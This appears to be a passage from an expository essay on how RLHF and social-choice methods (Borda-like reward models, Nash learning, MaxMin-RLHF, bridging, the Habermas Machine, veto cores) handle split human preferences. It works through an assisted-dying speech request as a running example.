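Suppose the annotators for the assisted-dying request are split 60/40 and never make mistakes. Group 1 always prefers the speech as asked (A) to the speech with objections (C). Group 2, whose objection concerns the public, always prefers C to A. So 60% of the comparisons favour A over C whether x is 1 or 99. The scoring function ranks A first, C second and B (declining) last, and more comparisons of this kind would not change this order. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that such comparisons do not record how strong a preference is, or let annotators separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public.

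The trained model can still produce C, even though C ranks second. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, A's score is only about 0.27 higher than C's. In theory, the best policy for the training objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(strength × score), where "strength" is the strength of the training. Suppose the original model produced the three behaviours equally often. At a strength of 1, the trained model would write the speech as asked about 43% of the time and attach the objections about 33% of the time. At a strength of 10, it would do so about 93% and 6% of the time, respectively. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong training can magnify small gaps between scores in this way.

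Real annotators are less consistent, especially when two answers seem almost equally good. A common model of this, logistic choice, says that a person who values one option d points more than another will pick it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s × d/100)), where s is the person's sensitivity to differences. At s = 5, the person picks an option worth 0 over one worth 100 about 0.7% of the time, and one worth 90 over one worth 100 about 38% of the time.

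| Pooled choices at 60/40 | No errors, any x | s = 5, x = 90 | s = 5, x = 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A over C | 60% | 38% | 57% |
| C over B | 60% | 74% | 60% |
| Highest score | A | C | A |

At x = 90, C wins because group 1 hardly minds whether it gets A or C and often picks C, while group 2 almost never picks A. The data reflect the strength of people's preferences only through how inconsistent their choices are. With s = 5, C overtakes A once x reaches about 66, compared with 60 under averaging.

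More careful annotators would make the compromise less likely to get the highest score. At s = 20, when people make far fewer errors, A has the highest score even at x = 90. The calculation also depends on errors becoming more common as preferences weaken. If annotators err because they are tired or have misread an answer, their mistakes give no information about how much they would mind a concession.

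### The voting rule inside the scoring function

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a scoring function fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, which here means how often each option beats a randomly chosen alternative. According to Halpern and colleagues, the identity behind this result appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. The result explains the order in the error-free case, where A wins 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 40%.

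Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise pupils applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the advice for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant. A fair compromise might be a short note about it, but whether the note would score higher than leaving the grant out depends on how often richer users picked each option, not on how much the note would help poorer students.

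The researchers also propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about the answer or be judging it by different standards. In their experiments, some annotators had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Marking down answers with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers that users had obtained by tricking a chatbot. In principle, the same approach would favour C, which both groups value equally, over A, which they value very differently. But the experiments tested resistance to misuse, not whether the method finds compromises.

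Adding a clumsier version of C to the answers annotators compare would put C ahead of A, as it would in a Borda vote. Language models easily produce many variants of one answer, so the choice of which answers to sample can determine which one comes out ahead. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but developers must still decide how to measure similarity.

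Many developers first simplify the data by taking a majority vote on each pair of answers and recording only the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that the scoring function then ranks answers by the number of one-to-one contests they win. With s = 5 and many annotators for each pair, C has to beat A directly, which it does only once x is just over 70. Recording only the winner discards the inconsistency that showed group 1's preference was mild.

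Another approach is to collect more information from each person. A population that is indifferent between two answers and one that is bitterly split can both produce a 50/50 result, so a single comparison per person cannot show which answer a more egalitarian rule would select. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each is. Developers could then optimise for the Nash product or any other rule. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

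### How much satisfaction training can lose

The Borda count can miss the option with the highest average value. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much worse the result can be. They divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a training method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

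For the assistant, the loss is modest when s = 5. Training wrongly prefers A to C only when x is between 60 and about 66, so the ratio never exceeds 1.1. Without errors, the loss is larger. At x = 99, the assistant gives an average of 60 when it could give 99, a ratio of 1.65.

The worst populations that Gölz and colleagues describe contain no compromise option. Suppose 20% of people value one answer at 100 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 10. With s = 5, the minority almost always picks its favourite, while the majority picks against it only 62% of the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits about 50/50. The minority's favourite is worth 20 on average and each of the others is worth 8, but the pooled data don't distinguish them.

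Using examples like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person gives one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s))

This limit is about 2.5 at s = 5. If people choose their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case. Ordinary RLHF has a higher distortion than this limit, even when developers don't restrict how far the model moves from its original behaviour. The best upper bound they can prove for RLHF's distortion in that case is the square of the limit, or about 6.4 at s = 5.

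Limiting how far training can move the model from the original model makes the worst case much worse. In one of the paper's examples, most comparisons involve a popular answer the original model almost never gives. The scoring function fits those comparisons well but misjudges the two answers the model does give. Training then favours an answer only a tiny minority likes over one the large majority likes a little. The loss can grow exponentially with s. Because the minority sees no value in the majority's answer, this too is a failure to serve the average user rather than a failure to compromise.

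### Training against rival answers

Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other policy. It does not give each answer a single score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is the lowest possible, even when the model has to stay close to its original behaviour.

Despite its better worst-case guarantee, Nash learning misses the compromise slightly more often than the ordinary scoring function in this dispute. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that Nash learning always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, and mixes several answers only if there is none. With two groups and no errors, the winner is A, whatever x is. With s = 5, Nash learning switches to C when x is just over 70, whereas the ordinary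 scoring function switches at about 66.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that when there is no Condorcet winner, the method produces a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average in majority comparisons. In the hiring decision whose majorities ran in a circle, applicant A would have a 20% chance and applicants B and C 40% each. These probabilities depend on the sizes of the majorities, so they differ from the population shares that proportional chances voting uses. A minority's preferred option gets no chance if it loses every one-to-one comparison.

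Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced the simultaneous contest with one in which the players take turns. A leader gives an answer, then a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. They trained a small language model with half a billion parameters, using a preference model they had built from human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. By the preference model's scores, the leader's answers beat those from ordinary RLHF about 61% of the time and were level with those from Nash learning. The follower's answers beat Nash learning's 59% of the time by the same measure.

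These scores show which answers the preference model rated higher overall, not whether the winning answers balanced the five qualities. There were no opposed groups and no designated compromise. Pásztor and colleagues designed the follower partly so that individual users could ask for another version until they got one they liked. In their example with three equally common rankings that form a cycle, every user gets their favourite within three answers. Letting users ask again would not settle the dispute over the speech, because group 2 objects to other users getting A.

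### Protecting the smaller group

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a single averaged objective disadvantages minority groups from the design stage, and that changes made after deployment treat only the symptoms. It recommends preserving the differences between groups while learning the reward scores. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) does this by fitting a separate reward model to each group, then training the language model to raise the score of whichever group is worst off.

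With the scores in the assisted-dying table, this method would choose C whenever x is above 50. Below 50, it would produce A and B equally often. These results would be the same whether group 2 made up 40% of the population or 4%, so the method protects a minority because group size does not affect its choice. It also needs a common scale for the groups' scores, which comparison data alone cannot provide.

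Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews. The majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. A compromise was available, since a review can be both. But the method brought the minority's scores roughly level with the majority's only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data. With less data, the estimates of what the minority wanted were too poor for the method to protect the minority.

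Mukherjee and colleagues' own version learns the features that matter to people from everyone's choices, then how much weight each group gives them. On film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it gave the minority better scores than MaxMin-RLHF, with win rates up to 20% higher. The improvement was greatest when the minority was small. These scores suggest that the model moved towards answers that served both groups, but they did not count such answers. Wanting a short review is also much easier to reconcile with wanting a positive one than A is with B.

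*APPA* (2026) compares three ways of combining groups' scores during training: averaging them, using the lowest, and adapting the weights as training proceeds. One test covered questions on which people in eight countries disagreed. Training with adaptive weights raised the lowest score for any country from about 0.66–0.72 to about 0.81–0.84 across the three models tested. In a harder version of the test, training on the lowest score made the results more equal but left the worst-off country with a lower score than adaptive weights did.

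The scores in *APPA* measure how well a model's answers match each country's opinions. A model can improve its scores by reproducing the range of opinion, without giving any single answer that people from different countries would accept. The test therefore shows that developers can treat groups more evenly, but not that the models found compromise options.

### Training towards a bargain or a midpoint

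Some researchers have tried to train models on bargaining objectives. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) finds that these and other social welfare objectives make training fairer and reduce the dominance of one group, but that the results depend strongly on which formula developers choose.

A formula that can find poor compromises in theory may also be hard to train. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports several attempts to replace the weighted sum in proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm, to reach the options that weighted sums miss. One adjusted the weights in a way that corresponds to maximising a product of the objectives, as the Nash bargaining solution does. This could in theory reach the missing options, but all the alternatives made training unstable and gave worse results, because the algorithm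 limits the size of each update in a way designed for an ordinary sum. The failures came from combining these particular formulas with this algorithm, so a different algorithm might do better.

A bargain can also emerge without anyone programming it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies a model that repeatedly learns from its own outputs after two groups select the ones they like. When the groups want very different things, the model settles into producing each group's preferred kind of output in proportion to that group's influence. This is the weighted Nash bargaining solution when nothing in between is worth having. Simulations matched the prediction almost perfectly when the two kinds of output were far apart. For the assistant, the result would be A 60% of the time and B 40%, a lottery between the extremes. The experiment did not include an attractive middle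 option, so it does not show whether the same process would settle on C.

Another approach is to decide in advance that the middle is best. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), researchers generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each political topic, so a middle response was always available. An AI judge then placed the model's own answers on a scale from 1 to 5 between the two, and a 3 received the highest reward. A second judge scored helpfulness, and an unhelpful answer received no reward, however balanced it was.

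But the midpoint between two political positions may not be something both sides value. The method doesn't measure how supporters of either side rate the balanced answer, so that answer's x could be 80 or 20. The helpfulness rule also favours one side in some disputes. If a company used it for requests like the speech on assisted dying, declining would earn nothing, which matches group 1's position rather than a neutral starting point.

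None of this work shows how ordinary users would respond to a compromise in practice. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes that developers had not yet applied methods based on social choice theory to widely available models.

### Compromises that never reach the vote

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of whether language models choose a compromise when one is available. Copies of one model represented three groups, each with instructions to get the best result for its own group. One representative chose a plan for all three to vote on. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

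In 12 games with GPT-4.1, the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one of the eight plans was better than the fallback for everyone. Ali ran each game twice under each voting rule. With majority voting, 15 of the 24 votes led to a change, and every change left one group worse off than under the fallback. When all three had to agree, only two votes led to a change, and both adopted the compromise. Unanimity protected the groups from losses but rarely produced an agreement, because the representatives put the compromise to a final vote in only those two cases.

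A second experiment used another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and a shorter menu with two compromises. The representative whose group stood to lose could first ask for a particular plan. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan put to the vote | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
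| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The plan put to the vote has the largest total, 181 points against 169 for the requested plan, so averaging with equal weights would select it. A majority vote would also pass it, since two of the three groups gain, but the requesting group loses nine points. The Nash bargaining solution is the plan with the largest product of gains over the fallback. That is the requested plan, with a product of 10 × 16 × 18 = 2,880, compared with 640 for the other compromise. Ali used a unanimity rule, so when the requesting group's representative voted no, everyone got the fallback.

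The same thing happened in most of the 60 games, although the representative at risk asked for a compromise every time. With only a reminder that the plan needed three votes, the proposers secured a compromise in six games. When Ali also showed them how many groups would gain from each plan, they did so in 31. Across both conditions, the voters approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the representative at risk rejected all 83 that would have taken points from its group.

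In these games, unlike the dispute over the assistant, everyone could do better than the fallback and all the payoffs were known. Both models were less capable than the best available when Ali published the results, and stronger ones might propose better plans. Even so, the count of winners only brought the proposers up to chance, since two of the four plans were compromises and a random pick would have offered one half the time. Always voting on the requested plan would have put a compromise before the representatives in all 60 games, though Ali did not test that rule.

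## Systems that draft the compromise before anyone chooses

In most of Ali's games, the compromise was listed as an option but never reached the final vote. In many real decisions, it isn't listed because nobody has thought of it. If the company with the assistant lists only writing the speech (A) and declining (B), no rule can select the compromise (C), however highly both groups would rate it.

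In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) call this the problem of unforeseen alternatives. Their example is the 2016 Brexit referendum, which let voters choose only between staying in the European Union and leaving it. The House of Commons did not vote on arrangements in between until three years later.

Language models can easily write new options, but the voters' existing ballots don't cover options written after they voted. Models may help with this problem too. Fish and colleagues suggest letting people describe their views in their own words, so that a model can predict how they would rate any new proposal.

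### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

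Each member first privately wrote a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafted possible group statements from these paragraphs, and a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The members saw several such winners, ranked them themselves, and wrote criticisms of the one that came first. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members voted again.

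To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and trained one member of each to mediate. They promised these mediators a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

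The criticisms improved the statements. In three further samples, members preferred the revised version to the first one in 64% to 68% of cases. In a separate test, they also preferred revisions by a system that was given their criticisms to revisions by one that wasn't, so the preference was not just due to the extra work they had put in by then.

To measure the minority's influence, Tessler and colleagues used a language tool to place every text on a scale from disagreement to agreement. In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29% of members on average. The positions of the first statements matched a weight of 0.29 for the minority's opinions, and those of the revised statements matched a weight of 0.36. This resembles the redesigned C, which leaned towards the larger group but gave the smaller one something. But a text's position doesn't measure how much anyone likes it. Outside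 judges saw no difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view, and thought the machine's captured the majority view better.

Some members also changed their minds. The gap in support between the two sides of a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one sample the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Reading one another's opinions without a mediator had no such effect. The majority gained members in 29% to 32% of divided rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%, so part of the agreement came from people joining the larger side.

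The researchers then ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not move.

Endorsing a statement also commits people to less than accepting a decision does. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of the discussion without fully sharing its view. Both groups in the dispute over the speech might endorse "assistants should help people take part in debate and treat grave subjects with care", but the company still wouldn't know whether to write the speech. The trial shows that a model can draft text that opposed people approve of, but not that they would accept a rule based on it.

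### Voting on the drafts

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze voting method, which always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this makes the method majoritarian. They point out that the minority's measured influence is an average over the experiments, so it guarantees nothing to any particular group.

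If the vote favours the majority, the minority has to rely on the drafts to include statements it can accept. According to Chooi and colleagues, the machine sampled 16 drafts, kept the winner of the simulated vote, and repeated this until it had four statements to show the members. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, concede that the system did nothing to ensure the drafts were varied beyond checking for exact duplicates. They also report that the simulated vote contributed more than any other component to members' endorsement.

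Chooi and colleagues would replace the vote with a condition called the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The core consists of the drafts that no coalition of voters can block. A coalition with a share t of the voters can block a draft if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − t of the possible drafts to it. For example, 40% of the voters can block a draft if they all prefer more than 60% of the possible drafts to it.

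In the assisted-dying dispute, the result depends on how often the model drafts each behaviour. The table treats drafts of the same kind as equally good.

| Drafts like A | Drafts like B | Drafts like C | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | one third | one third | C |
| 55% | 35% | 10% | A |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | B |

With equal numbers of each kind of draft, group 2 blocks A because it prefers two-thirds of the drafts to A. Group 1 blocks B for the same reason, and neither group can block C. In the second row, group 1 can block C because it prefers 55% of the drafts to C, more than the 40% it needs, and group 2 can no longer block A.

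The second row shows a problem with the proposal. Chooi and colleagues say the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and one of their suggestions is to have the model write from the viewpoint of randomly chosen members of the population. If each draft stated that person's favourite, about 60% would be like A, and A would win. The veto protects compromises only when the model drafts enough of them. The veto also uses only rankings, so in the first row C would survive whether x is 1 or 99.

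The veto does stop some outcomes that the Schulze method allows. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority likes the insulting one best. The Schulze method elects it, because by design the number of near-identical rivals doesn't affect whether an option wins. Under the veto rule, any minority of more than 1% can block it.

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. Schulze and plurality voting sometimes chose statements that sizeable coalitions would have blocked. Asking a language model to directly write a common-ground statement worked well, except when the model was poorly matched to the population.

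Other critics question the aim. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into these systems. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument that a system's training data and its method of combining views already reflect a view of what deliberation is for. It also reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus. These objections matter less to a company that has to settle on one behaviour anyway than to a public assembly, which may do its job by making a disagreement clearer.

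Participants in the 2024 trial deliberated in groups of about five at most. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a system seeking the endorsement of thousands might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and merging the results in two further stages. But if every table chose by majority, a 40% minority spread evenly among them could lose at all 100.

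*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models summarise many opinions at once, using 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who considered their own view a minority one.

### A slate instead of a single statement

Fish and colleagues avoid the pressure towards blandness by asking for several statements. For a slate of five, their process first looks for a statement that a fifth of the participants would rate highly. It scores each candidate statement by the lowest rating it would get from its group, the fifth of participants who like it most. It then picks the statement with the highest score, assigns that statement's group to it, and repeats the search with everyone else.

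They prove that the resulting slate has a property they call balanced justified representation. Suppose that at least a fifth of the participants would all rate some possible statement at 80 or above. Then at least one member of that group must be assigned to a statement that they rate at 80 or above. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just those somebody proposed, but it assumes that the model finds the best statements and predicts ratings perfectly.

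To test the process, Fish and colleagues collected written opinions on abortion from 100 US residents and reduced them to five statements. They matched each statement to an equal share of a second sample of 100 people. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented.

That is an impressive result on a divisive subject, but it concerns how well a slate describes people's views. With a 60/40 split, a slate of five could have three statements in favour of writing the speech, two in favour of declining, and no compromise. Like the Method of Equal Shares in city budgets, the process gives each side a proportional share. If Fish and colleagues' process had to produce just one statement, it would pick the one whose lowest rating was highest. That would be C at any x above 0, even where both groups would prefer a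 coin toss.

### Bridging methods

Bridging methods leave the writing to people and then look for items that opposed camps both approve of. Chooi and colleagues note that Polis and Remesh, platforms where participants submit statements and react to one another's, both rank statements this way. The largest example is Community Notes, which the social network X launched publicly in 2021. Volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. According to *Community Notes* (2025), the public sees a note only if enough contributors with different outlooks rate it helpful.

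*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula. The program predicts each rating as

general mood + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

It infers the positions from the pattern of ratings, without using data on anyone's politics. If one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, the last term can account for the difference. The helpfulness term measures the remaining approval, and X publishes a note when that term reaches 0.40.

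Suppose raters fall into two camps at positions +1 and −1, a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and the general mood is 0.3. If we ignore differences in friendliness and the penalties that keep the estimates small, a note's helpfulness is the midpoint between the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.3. If everyone in one camp and no one in the other approves of a note, it scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and stays hidden, because it needs 0.40 to appear. If half of the second camp also approves, it scores 0.45 and appears. No note can reach 0.40 without approval from at least 40% of each camp.

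The size of the camps does not affect this calculation, so the one-sided note scores 0.2 whether its supporters make up 60% or 90% of the raters. Bridging of this kind is therefore close to averaging with equal weights for the two camps, plus a minimum score. Under equal weights, C beats A whenever x is above 50. A company that wanted more compromises could get them this way, but it would have to tell group 1 that its extra members did not affect the result.

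X's version places everyone on a single line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which is to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, and notes that X expects to add dimensions as its data grow. Until then, a note can bridge the main political divide and still split people over something else. Chooi and colleagues similarly criticize bridging in general for protecting only the camps the program has identified, whereas the veto core protects every coalition.

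When no note qualifies, X shows none. The company with the assistant cannot do the same, because every reply to the request, including a refusal, is one of the behaviours in dispute.

### Simulated negotiations

Some researchers want models to negotiate over the options as well as write them. *Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) starts from real disagreements about streets in Montreal. The study involved 35 residents, including wheelchair users, older people and LGBTQ+ people. Twelve of the residents rated photographs of 20 streets from 1 to 4 for accessibility, inclusivity, looks and practicality, first alone and then in discussion groups.

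Discussion resolved disputes about facts, such as whether a kerb had a ramp, but not disputes that came from people's values or experience. For example, some LGBTQ+ participants liked lively streets with visible signs of welcome, while older participants found the same streets noisy and crowded. Robinson's distinction between the cinema and the holiday fits these results well and suggests that a drafting system should find out which kind of dispute it faces before looking for a middle option.

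Mushkani and colleagues then built a small program that imitates negotiation. It averages the groups' ratings, gives more weight to the groups furthest from the average, and repeats. LGBTQ+ participants rated one street's inclusivity at 3, while five other groups rated it between 1.7 and 2. The plain average was 2.07. After one round, the LGBTQ+ group's weight had risen from a sixth to a third, and the weighted average was 2.22. The residents had settled on 2.6 when they talked.

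The program keeps an unusual view from disappearing, but it also rewards exaggeration. If the LGBTQ+ group had reported 4 instead of 3, the first-round result would have risen by about 0.35, twice as much as the plain average would have. The program also only scores existing streets and doesn't propose designs that the groups might prefer. Mushkani and colleagues suggest having language models play the groups and exchange proposals, which could produce such designs.

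Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a model to draft compromises. They gave two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model opposed roles, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and had them discuss one of 1,100 invented dilemmas. The copies had up to seven turns to agree on a plan. Another AI scored each agreed plan from 0 to 5 by how far it expanded people's knowledge, power, vitality and concern for others, and the score was 0 if the copies failed to agree.

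During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the copies needed fewer turns. An AI judge preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's 57% to 63% of the time, depending on how the models generated text. A third model, trained towards the same goals but without any negotiation, became worse than the original at resolving conflicts.

In one test case, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One role defends confidentiality and the other argues for justice. The trained model proposed guiding the client to confess voluntarily, and the judge favoured this synthesis. The plan is good if the client agrees, but otherwise the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice.

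The scoring encourages agreements like this, because any agreed plan earns at least as much as a deadlock. Anantaprayoon and colleagues recognise that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They did not measure how well each plan served the two roles, and no people judged the results. Their model has learned to propose a compromise, which Ali's proposers often failed to do, but nobody has checked whether the x of its compromises is high.

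### Asking the public about an assistant's rules

AI companies have tried versions of these methods on their own rules. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis to vote on short rules and add their own. The researchers left out rules that divided the opinion groups Polis identified, combined the rules that had support across the groups into a written constitution, and trained a model on it.

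Bridging is well suited to finding shared principles, but leaving out a contested rule does not settle how the model should behave. When a user asks for the speech on assisted dying, a model trained on the agreed rules would still respond in some way, depending on its earlier training and some loosely related principle, such as being helpful or balanced. Group 2 could fairly complain that its objection was dropped during drafting, before anyone weighed it.

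In 2025, OpenAI's collective alignment project asked about 1,000 people from various countries to compare possible answers to contested requests. OpenAI then checked their preferences against its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed some passages where the two differed. Comparing whole answers makes it harder for people to agree on a phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. But the participants only advised, because OpenAI's staff decided which changes to adopt.

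### Letting users choose for themselves

Fish and colleagues mention that OpenAI has also sought public input on how far assistants should adapt to each user's tastes. If assistants adapted completely, many disputes would need no compromise. For example, someone who wants blunt feedback and someone who wants gentle feedback could both have their first choice.

How much individual settings help depends on how much people care about what the assistant does for others. Let h be the share of group 2's concern that is about its own members' assistants; the rest is about what group 1's assistants write. If everyone chooses their own setting, group 1 gets 100 points and group 2 gets 100h. Both groups do better than under any C when h = 1, but when h = 0 the result is the same as under A.

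At intermediate values of h, the groups may disagree about whether to have settings. When x = 80, settings have a higher average than C if h is above 0.5, because 60 + 40h is then more than 80. Group 2 prefers settings only if h is above 0.8. Group 1 always prefers them, so it has a reason to insist that the matter is private. In the dispute over the speech, h is close to 0, so settings would do little for group 2.

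Someone also has to choose, on behalf of everyone, the default settings and the limits on what users may change. For instance, the company could let users control private drafts and apply C only to text meant for publication. That might satisfy more people than either rule alone, but a user can always publish a private draft.
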